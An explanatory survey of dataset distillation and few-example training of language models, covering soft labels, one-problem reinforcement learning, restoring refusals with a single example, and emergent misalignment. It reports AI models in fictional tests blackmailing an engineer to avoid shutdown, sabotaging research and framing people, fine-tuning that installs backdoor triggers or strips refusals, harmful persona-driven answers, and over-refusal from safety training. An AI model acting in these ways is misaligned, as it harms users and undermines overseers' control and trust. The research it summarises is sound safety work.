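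These soft labels hold far more data than ordinary ones. Picking one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, while a soft label with 1,000 probabilities takes 2 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Training for 200 passes over 50 images per class, with a new soft label for each image on every pass, uses ten million labels, or 20 gigabytes. Much of this data is redundant, but it comes from a network trained on every photograph in the dataset. Researchers can avoid storing the labels by running that network during training, but the new network still learns from a trained model as well as from a few images. A model's outputs can also pass on traits that nobody intended, as a later section describes.

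Soft labels also make the choice of images less important. With many soft labels, 50 to 100 random photographs per class did about as well as larger or more carefully chosen subsets, given the same amount of training. With one soft label per image, the number of images still mattered, but their quality made little difference beyond about ten per class. Dey and colleagues traced this to how much each image influences training, which varies widely between images under ordinary labels but is nearly uniform under soft labels. They caution that the images still have to resemble real ones, so random noise would not work.

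They recommend judging distillation with ordinary labels, so that accuracy depends on the images themselves. On ImageNet-1K, RDED wins this comparison at ten images per class. It cuts patches out of real photographs, keeps those that a trained network classifies most confidently and stitches them together, without optimizing any pixels. The researchers' own variant, CA2D, takes its patches from photographs of a suitable difficulty and reaches 15.3%. The most successful "synthetic" images in this comparison are therefore collages of real ones, but they lose their lead over a good coreset as the budget grows. At 100 images per class, CA2D reaches 46.3%, slightly below the best subset of whole photographs, at about 47%.

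On Tiny ImageNet, optimized images have an advantage over randomly selected ones when both have ordinary labels. Models trained on images from trajectory matching reached 20.1% accuracy, compared with 6.9% for random images. The advantage disappeared when both sets got one soft label per image from the same source, with each reaching 26.1%.

### What a distilled example can encode

*Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations* (Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi, 2026) works out what the synthetic inputs contain in a case simple enough to analyze exactly. Each input $x$ has $d$ coordinates, but the correct output depends on only $r$ combinations of them. If $r = 1$, the output is $\sigma(\beta \cdot x)$, where $\beta$ is a fixed direction and $\sigma$ is a function of one variable. A network with one hidden layer of $L$ units has to learn both $\beta$ and $\sigma$.

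Distillation begins with a random synthetic input $\tilde x$ and takes one gradient-matching step, averaged over many random starting networks. Kinoshita and colleagues proved that the new input is approximately a multiple of $H\tilde x$, where $H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the function to be learned. The function doesn't change along directions that are irrelevant to the output, so multiplying by $H$ removes the components of $\tilde x$ along those directions. If $r = 1$, only a multiple of $\beta$ remains, which is the one direction the network needs to find. The one-example lesson for ridge regression also used an input that pointed toward the target parameters.

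Training the hidden layer on this single point aligns its active units with $\beta$. For larger $r$, about $r^2$ points are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. According to earlier theory that the paper builds on, the number of random examples a network needs grows at least as fast as $d^2$. The number of synthetic points therefore depends on the task's complexity, and the size of the inputs affects only each point's length.

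After training on one point, the output layer still has to learn the curve $\sigma$. That takes about $L$ more numbers, which the researcher can store directly or put into a second distilled set. The total is about $r^2 d + L$ numbers, compared with about $Ld$ for the network itself. This comparison assumes that the recipient already has the same starting network.

Kinoshita and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units to learn a function that depends on a single direction in its ten-dimensional input. They distilled one point for training the hidden layer and a second set for the output layer. Training on this distilled data gave an error close to that of training on the full data, but replacing it with random training examples did not. Distillation needed a lot of data and computing, and the error kept falling as the researchers used more of both, up to 100,000 examples.

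They then reused the point for a different curve along the same direction. Even a network with new random starting weights, once trained on the point, could learn the new curve from relatively few fresh examples. The point evidently held information about the task that was useful to networks other than the one it was made for.

Results on real images loosely fit the theory. Earlier researchers had estimated that images effectively vary along 13 dimensions in MNIST, 19 in a dataset of house-number photographs and 26 in CIFAR-10. With 500 distilled images, accuracy falls as that number rises, from about 98% on MNIST to 82% on the house numbers and 54% on CIFAR-10. But there are only three datasets, and they differ in many other ways, so these results can't confirm the theory.

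### Moving to another network

The theory covers one small kind of network, and distilled images often work poorly on networks other than the one used to make them. The clearest tests use pretrained image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that describe its content. The encoder stays fixed, and only a simple classifier on top of it is trained on the distilled images.

In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) matched the gradients of this classifier alone. With the DINO-v2 encoder and ordinary labels, one synthetic image per class gave 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet-1K. One random photograph per class gave 50.3%, the most typical photograph of each class gave 69.5%, and all 1.3 million photographs gave 83.0%. The networks that Dey and colleagues trained from scratch reached at most 15.3% with ten images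 per class and ordinary labels. A pre-trained encoder can already distinguish kinds of objects, so the images only have to show which kind goes with which label.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Dataset Distillation to Large Vision–Language Models with Language–Label Mixing*, used the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL, an open model that handles both pictures and text. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they reached 92.4% accuracy with one image per class, compared with 94.3% for the full data. About 2.6 points of that accuracy came from replacing ordinary labels with ones that use the language model to place similar classes closer together.

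Both groups also tried their images on other encoders. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 with one image per class:

| Encoder in use | Random photographs (Cazenavette and colleagues) | Images made for DINO-v2 | Random photographs (Peng and colleagues) | Images made for Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.6% | 77.0% | 54.4% | 46.9% |
| EVA-02 | 64.5% | 86.8% | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| MoCo-v3 | 61.4% | 78.8% | 60.0% | 42.0% |

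On every encoder, the images made for DINO-v2 performed far better than random photographs, while those made for Qwen3-VL performed worse, although they had been excellent on Qwen3-VL itself.

Cazenavette and colleagues found that images overfit to one encoder if the algorithm adjusts the pixels directly. They instead built each image from coarse to fine layers, and randomly flipped it, cropped it and added noise during distillation. Peng and colleagues also used layers and random changes, so these techniques can't fully explain how well images transfer between encoders. Some encoders may be too different from each other. On ImageNet-1K, images made for CLIP scored 39.5% on MoCo-v3, barely more than the 38.8% from random photographs. The distillation method matters too, since an earlier method from Peng's group averaged only 51% to 52% when they transferred its images between the same four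 encoders that Cazenavette and colleagues had used. Anyone who plans to share a distilled dataset would have to test it on the networks that other people will train.

### Why text is harder

An optimizer can't adjust text in small steps, as it can the brightness of a pixel, because text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and researchers can optimize embeddings as they would pixels. But the optimized embeddings work only on models with the same embeddings, and replacing each one with the nearest real token tends to produce gibberish that models learn very little from.

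Researchers have found several ways to distill a dataset into synthetic text. One method, DiLM, trains a language model to write texts whose gradients match those of the real data. Another groups real texts by meaning and converts the center of each group back into words. *TAKE* (2026) criticizes DiLM for matching gradients only at certain checkpoints and the grouping method for ignoring the task's loss. A third method, GradMM, alternates between adjusting embeddings to match gradients and mapping them to real tokens. It matches only the gradients of the model's last layer to reduce computation.

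*Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, December 2025) reviewed the field. Nearly all the work it covered dealt with classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and nobody had distilled text using a model with more than 1.5 billion parameters. One exception to the focus on classification was UniDetox, which aims to make language models less toxic. It compares a model with a copy fine-tuned on toxic text, and generates text to which the original assigns a much higher probability than the copy does. Text generated with a version of GPT-2 also reduced toxicity in models with about seven billion parameters.

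As Pakdamansavoji and colleagues explain, classification suits distillation because every example of a class trains the model to produce the same word, such as "positive". The examples' gradients therefore point in largely the same direction, and a few synthetic texts can reproduce their sum. The gradients from a set of essays or programs probably have much less in common, so a handful of examples would fail to capture most of them.

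A method published in November 2026 removes the need for labels. It sorts texts into groups, using existing records or automatic clustering, and finds the words to which the model gives a higher probability after texts in one group than after texts in general. These words replace the label. On five classification datasets, the method beat the best selection of real examples by ten percentage points with as few as five synthetic texts. Using coreset selection to shrink the pool of real texts before distillation cut the running time by 30% at similar accuracy. The model, phi-1.5, has only 1.3 billion parameters.

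In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models well above that size, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 50 to 200 synthetic sequences. They tested the models on math, programming and general knowledge rather than classification. Each sequence starts as ordinary web text, and the method changes its input embeddings so that a training step on them reduces the model's loss on a reference set. The tokens the model has to predict stay the same. The models are trained directly on the optimized embeddings instead of on readable text.

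The gains were small. Training on 50 synthetic sequences raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a competition math test from 32.7% to 34.2%, compared with 33.0% after training on the unaltered text. With 200 sequences, the largest model went from 94.5% to 97.2% on the grade-school math test GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues compared their data only with the same number of real sequences, so the results don't show whether the synthetic ones could replace a much larger dataset.

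The sequences are also far bigger than the text they came from. In the smallest Llama model, each embedding is 2,048 numbers, so 50 sequences of 2,048 embeddings take up about 420 megabytes at 16 bits per number. The original tokens would take up about 0.2 megabytes.

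## Aligning a language model with few examples

A pretrained language model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, add more questions or start an argument, because its training data contained all of these. Developers therefore align the model by fine-tuning it to follow instructions, answer honestly and decline to help with serious harm. Many researchers have argued that alignment needs little data, because a model trained on millions of helpful answers and polite refusals can already produce both. The new examples would only have to select a behavior learned in pretraining. In the terms of the earlier sections, the model's prior already favors the target, so the teacher needs to supply few bits.

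OpenAI tried aligning a model with few examples in 2021, when it fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on 80 sample texts about sensitive topics, written to reflect values the company had chosen. *LIMA* (2023) made the idea explicit as the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. *LIMA* used 1,000 prompts and responses, mostly from question-and-answer forums or written by hand, and aimed for varied prompts but responses in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. Responses in one style probably push the model in similar directions, which is also why a few synthetic texts can replace a large set of labeled film reviews.

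Even if the hypothesis is true, alignment could still take a lot of data, because a model may be able to behave well in some situations but need many examples before it does so reliably in every situation.

### One math problem

The most extreme evidence that training selects existing abilities comes from mathematics. In reinforcement learning on math problems, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how few problems this training needs, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model specialized in mathematics. Training on one geometry problem raised the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including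 that one, gave the same score.

Training on another single problem worked about as well. The task is to find the wind speed that would put a certain pressure on a sail, and the last step is to take the cube root of 2,048. The dataset lists the answer as 12.8, although the true value is closer to 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%. It can't have learned much mathematics from a problem it could already nearly solve, yet its accuracy rose in all seven branches of mathematics on the test.

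Wang and colleagues found these two problems by training on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training. As with a distilled dataset, the small number of examples leaves out the computation used to find them. The search was mostly unnecessary, though, since 12 of the 14 problems they tried one at a time, including some from the middle and bottom of the ranking, raised the score by 28 to 38 points. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two, because one had a wrong answer on file and the other was too hard.

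Counting only one example also leaves out most of the training data. In ordinary fine-tuning, an example contains the response the model should imitate, but here it contains only a question and a way to check the answer, and the model writes the responses itself. Each training step used 1,024 attempts at the same problem, so the model had made about 1.4 million attempts at the sail problem before it overfitted. By the end, it was filling its solutions to that problem with multilingual gibberish, but its solutions to the test problems were still readable and accurate.

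The researchers then changed what they rewarded. All the training runs in this table include a term that pushes the model toward more varied output, and the last run has nothing else:

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8, the listed answer | 74.8% |
| Reward for 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
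| Reward for 929725, an absurd answer | 64.4% |
| No reward | 63.4% |

About 27 of the 39 points appear without any information about which answer is right. Rewarding a plausible wrong answer does more harm than rewarding nothing, but the model still ends up 21 points above its starting score. (Each score comes from the best checkpoint on this test, which flatters every run.)

Some of the gain comes from fixing the format of the model's answers, which has little to do with mathematics. On one test problem, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues say that fixing the format may account for most of the improvement from some single problems, and that it also explains a large part of the gain from the full dataset. They found that the sail problem helped in ways beyond fixing the format.

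The gains also depend on the model. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the average score on six math tests rose from 17.5% to 19.0% after training on one problem, 21.0% after two and 19.8% after all 1,209. One problem was nearly as good as the whole set here too, but only because the whole set raised the score by just 2.3 points.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen math problem also improved a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem designed to combine several subjects worked better than any single natural problem.

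Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings out existing ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning, using 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The original model solved 10.0% of the problems per attempt, and the trained model solved 19.3%. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%, which is an improvement about a third as large as the one from training.

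They then had the original model generate its solutions but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90% of the gain. The original model wrote the other 96%, which seems to support selection strongly, but it couldn't find the right changes on its own. When it used its own first choice at such points, it solved 14.7% of the problems. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit, nor did a sampling method that favors the original model's most likely outputs.

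The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 token choices per solution, all taken from a model trained on about 17,000 problems. Even when training changes few tokens, the model can still have a lot to learn about which ones to change.

### One refusal

Companies that sell access to language models often let customers fine-tune them, and a small harmful dataset can remove a model's refusals, as a later section describes. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored these refusals with a single example. They first fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. To repair the models, they searched for the best example among 256 other harmful requests in 11 categories, each paired with a refusal written by Llama 2 7B Chat.

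The search is another case of training nested inside a search for data. Let $\theta_0$ be the original model, $\theta^*$ the damaged one and $\theta_w$ the damaged one after further training on the selection $w$. Apart from a small regularizing term, the search minimizes

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\theta_0 \,\Vert\, \theta_w)}_{\text{on harmful requests}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\theta^* \,\Vert\, \theta_w)}_{\text{on the customer's task}} ,$$

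where KL measures how much two models' responses differ. The repaired model should treat harmful requests as the original did, and keep whatever useful skill the customer's data taught it.

The winning example asks "How can I bypass system security checks?" and answers with a two-sentence refusal. The researchers trained each damaged model on it for ten passes. The table shows how often each model complied with 330 harmful requests:

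| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked on models damaged with 1,000 harmful examples. In another test, the harmful data had installed a backdoor, and Llama complied with 92.7% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Repairing the model with one refusal example that didn't contain the trigger reduced this to zero. The repair also preserved useful skills. A Llama model fine-tuned to write database queries, with 100 harmful examples mixed in, scored 97.3% on that task before the repair and 97.1% after.

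The search made less difference than you would expect from its mathematics. After the harmful training, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 95.2% of requests. Each of three general refusals reduced that rate to 0.3% or less. Refusals about a specific kind of harm reduced it to between 0.6% and 16.4%, and malware was the least effective topic. A defender could probably write a general refusal and skip the search. That matters because the search requires the original model's responses, and a defender who still has that model can go back to it unless the customer's fine-tuning is worth keeping.

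### Why one refusal can be enough

Choosing one of 256 candidate examples takes 8 bits, far too few to describe everything a model should refuse. The damaged models must still have been able to recognize harmful requests, so the example only had to change how they responded.

Zhang, He and colleagues explain the repair through the gradient, the direction in which training on the refusal moves the weights. For each weight matrix, the gradient is itself a matrix $G$, which one can split into separate directions of decreasing strength:

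$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

The top $k$ directions account for a share $\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2 \big/ \sum_i \sigma_i^2$ of the total. In the four open models analyzed, the top 20 of thousands of directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the total. A matrix with so few important directions is approximately low-rank.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The gradient from a single text is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one direction. A text of a few dozen tokens, whether a refusal or a recipe, can therefore change a weight matrix in only a few dozen directions.

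More importantly, different refusals move the model's weights in nearly the same directions. The researchers compared the gradient of one general refusal with the average over their whole set of refusals, and the overlap ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. If refusals are this similar, 256 of them would teach the model little more than one does. They also report that the main directions are nearly opposite to those of the harmful examples. In a more direct test, they moved the damaged models' weights along the 20 strongest directions instead of training them, which restored safety to its original level.

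The paper also proves that the number of training steps needed depends on how many directions matter, not on the model's size. Consistent with this, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. But the proof assumes that only a few directions matter, and it bounds the number of training steps, not the number of examples.

These results don't show that one example can align a model from scratch, because all the models had been through safety training before the researchers damaged them. The main experiments don't include the obvious comparison, which would be to use the same refusal to train a model that has only been pretrained.

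Refusal is also unusually easy to teach, because the same sentence is an acceptable response to almost any harmful request. A model that refused everything would comply with 0% of harmful requests, which is a perfect score. The repaired models complied slightly less often than the originals, so the repair may have made them too quick to refuse. The general tests cover exam questions, conversation, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. They show that the models could still do ordinary work, but they weren't designed to detect refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

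The result for GPT-4.1, OpenAI's commercial model, is less dramatic than the others. The repair used ten examples because that is the minimum for OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The model was also much less damaged to begin with: fine-tuning on ordinary database queries had raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 12.4%. The ten examples brought it back to 0%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with the same Llama model. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, they damaged Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with several fine-tuning methods, then tried to repair them with 500 or 950 examples from two standard safety datasets. The repairs were only partly effective, and some combinations of methods made a model less safe. The best repair method, which trains a model to prefer a safe response over an unsafe one, noticeably lowered Llama's scores on general tests. The two groups'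 results may differ because responses in these datasets vary, while flat refusals all train the model toward the same behavior. The groups also used different training methods and tests, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

### How far a lesson carries

A model trained on a few examples may learn too little from them or apply them too broadly. *Teaching language models with canonical examples* (2023) defines a task that tests for both problems. The teacher writes one simple statement of a fact or of a behavior to encourage or avoid, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The trained model must apply the lesson in natural text, handle similar-looking cases where the lesson doesn't apply, and otherwise stay close to the original model. A method that adjusts only a few components of a small model for each example did better on this task than ordinary training methods.

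Safety training often fails on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) found in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* that too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests. One standard test prompt is "How can I kill a Python process?", a programmer's question about stopping a program. Zhang, He and colleagues saw a related problem in their repairs. Additional refusals brought little further safety, and the models got noticeably worse at the customer's task. For a behavior as uniform as refusal, a small dataset may therefore be better as well as cheaper.

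Most of what developers want from an aligned model is less uniform. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with unethical behavior in its Claude 4 models. In tests with fictional scenarios, models acting as agents with their own goals sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of test.

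The researchers first generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well and fine-tuned the model on them, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the AI to reason about its ethics, and removed those instructions before training. They also tried data in which a user, rather than the AI, faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

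| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. If the advice conversations were as long as the other transcripts, there would have been about 1,000 of them, the same number as in LIMA.

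The effect of training depended heavily on the quality of the examples and could not have been predicted from their number alone. Claude wrote each example by drafting a dilemma and a response, then rewriting the response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the final rewrite, the rate of unethical actions after training was 19%, nearly as high as with no training at all.

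The two kinds of data differed even more in their effects on an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw something similar in its commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Training close to a test can therefore leave a developer worse off, because the test stops revealing misbehavior that mostly remains.

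Training on documents also generalized more widely. The researchers trained models on generated texts about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other tests. In one experiment, a large set of such texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents cut misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

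Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In their view, when a test put the model in an unfamiliar role, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction in which AIs turn on people. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The superficial alignment hypothesis therefore needs a qualification, because pretraining supplies both good and bad behavior, and a small dataset may select the good behavior only in situations that resemble its examples.

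These results come from one company's models and tests. The model trained on scenarios and advice already had extensive alignment training, while the experiments with documents and stories started from models that had only been pretrained. The researchers say that their audits can't rule out misbehavior in situations they didn't test. Anthropic's more recent *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Yet some narrow datasets change a model's behavior far more widely than intended, as the next section explains.

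Narrow fixes sometimes generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods and data to fix ten known problems, such as deception and excessive flattery. Each agent worked on one problem and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks may have helped, since a fix that exploits the quirks of one is unlikely to improve results on the others. But the agents knew which failure to look for, whereas Anthropic's developers did not when they trained Claude 4.

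### Restoring, eliciting and installing

The amount of data needed to align a model depends partly on the model's earlier training. Alignment training may restore a behavior that the model once learned but later training suppressed, elicit one that the model is capable of but doesn't reliably show, or instill one that the model's prior lacks or works against.

Restoring safe behavior appears to need the least data, from one example to a few dozen. Besides the one-refusal repair, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used 30 training prompts to make VibeThinker-3B safer. Other developers had built this small model by training an instruction-following Qwen model to reason at length. In each round, the method creates 30 slightly altered copies of the model, has another AI model grade their responses, and shifts the weights toward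 the better copies. It also rewards helpful answers to harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything scores poorly. VibeThinker largely kept its math skills. However, the same AI model graded the responses in training and in the final evaluation, and Latif and colleagues leave open whether the gains extend to other models and tests. As with the single math problem, the method also generated and graded far more responses than the number of prompts suggests.

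For eliciting refusals, the best evidence on quantity comes from Pham and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. They describe this as keeping a model from forgetting its safety training. But Meta released Llama 2 7B as a pretrained model, alongside a separate chat version with safety training. If they used the model they name, there was little safety training to forget, and the examples had to elicit refusals instead. The table shows how often the model gave an unsafe response to harmful requests worded to get around its safeguards:

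| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals of harmful requests, spread across topics |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With 50 refusals in its training data, the model was still unsafe about half the time, and most of the improvement came by 500. Choosing the examples well helped most with small sets, as it did for coresets. The one-refusal repair needed far fewer examples, but the models' different histories may explain only part of that gap. The requests here were harder, and the refusals were mixed with thousands of examples of compliance, making up at most 5% of the training data. The repair trained only on the refusal.

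Eliciting a behavior can take much less data when the model generates its own attempts, as in the experiments with one math problem, or when the behavior is mostly a matter of format. It takes more when the behavior has to appear in many situations. Training on the 3 million tokens of advice probably also counts as eliciting, because Claude could already reason about ethics when asked.

The amount of data needed to instill a behavior depends on how much the model has to learn. Instilling a preference for cats took at most 400 short question-and-answer pairs. Anthropic's constitution is much longer, and the models had not seen it in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues used millions of tokens of documents to teach it, and results tended to improve with more data.

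The form of the data also mattered. After the same documents were converted into chats in which the AI answers questions about its values, the models trained on them recalled the constitution less accurately and made more things up. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, while chats mainly teach them how to respond. A chat that presents unfamiliar claims may teach a model to invent answers.

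Models trained on the documents also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Adding chats in which the AI answers in line with the constitution did not remove the gap, which was also present in Claude Opus 4.5.

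## When a small dataset teaches more than it shows

Training Claude on Anthropic's test-like scenarios improved its behavior in similar scenarios and hardly anywhere else. Other narrow datasets change what a model does in situations unrelated to the examples. The examples alone don't determine which will happen, because many different behaviors fit any small dataset.

Suppose a model can behave well or badly in each of 1,000 situations, and the training data cover 100 of them. There are $2^{900}$ ways to behave in the rest. Someone who reads the data will expect one of these, perhaps that the model will copy the examples in similar situations and otherwise stay as it was. The learner also ends up with one of them, but it starts from a different prior. If $V(D)$ is the set of models that fit the dataset $D$, then roughly

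$$\theta_{\text{expected}} = \arg\max_{\theta \in V(D)} P_{\text{reader}}(\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{learned}} = \arg\max_{\theta \in V(D)} P_{\text{learner}}(\theta),$$

where each $P$ is a prior. The two models agree on the examples. The gap between them is everything they would do differently on other inputs, and nobody can list what a language model's prior contains.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found the best-known case of a small dataset teaching more than it shows, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. Afterward, the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves and others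 that argued for wiping out humanity.

The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. The misalignment didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The requested code had the same kind of flaws, so what the model learned must have depended on what the flaws implied about the assistant's intentions.

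"Writes insecure code" and "harms users whenever it can" both fit the original examples. A reader would expect the model to learn the first, but GPT-4o moved partway toward the second. This is partly explained by what the model was like before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activations on each test question before any harmful training. The activations predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmful the answers later became. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that adding a particular signal to the activations of a model that had not been fine-tuned made its answers misaligned but still fluent, and that a stronger signal made them more misaligned. The model could evidently produce such answers before fine-tuning.

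### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They counted a model as affected only if insecure code made it significantly worse than secure code did. GPT-4o was affected, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were affected in both training runs. Three others were affected in one run.

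The misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the performance on the coding task. OpenAI doesn't give customers intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so the researchers lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

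"Avoided" here means only that the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Given adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B, one of the two large models, behaved much like the fully trained version. Stopping early may therefore leave some misalignment that ordinary questions don't reveal.

Early stopping also failed with other data. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models the researchers tested, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90% of task performance. Similarly, when Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, its other answers generally became more harmful the better it fit the data, and changing the learning-rate schedule didn't help. Bad advice is much closer to the test questions than bad code is, so the model has less far to generalize.

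Researchers also disagree about how to measure the effect. A second language model usually grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Without the coherence requirement, the grader may mark gibberish as misaligned, and the measured rate of misalignment then rises whenever training damages a model's fluency.

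Even with that requirement, the rates can be hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, describes fine-tuning on two sets of harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. The grader classified 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately harmful code. The paper concludes that harmless data can cause emergent misalignment. But in one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B scored about 7% without any fine-tuning.

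Domingues and colleagues therefore compared each fine-tuned model with its own starting point and with a control trained on good answers to the same prompts. They scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination, on 3,202 test items. The controls showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviors had become worse. The researchers trained each model only once per dataset, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

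### Harmless facts

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training on harmless examples can have broad effects on a model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Another dataset contained 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his love of Wagner's music. No single fact identifies him, but a model trained on all of them took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

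A model can make this inference without any training. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put such facts into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53.

Bayes' rule shows how so few facts can be enough. Suppose each fact is four times as likely if the speaker is Hitler as it would be otherwise. Ten of them multiply the odds by $4^{10}$, or about a million, so a one-in-a-million possibility becomes about as likely as not. A person who checks each fact separately for harm would miss this combined effect.

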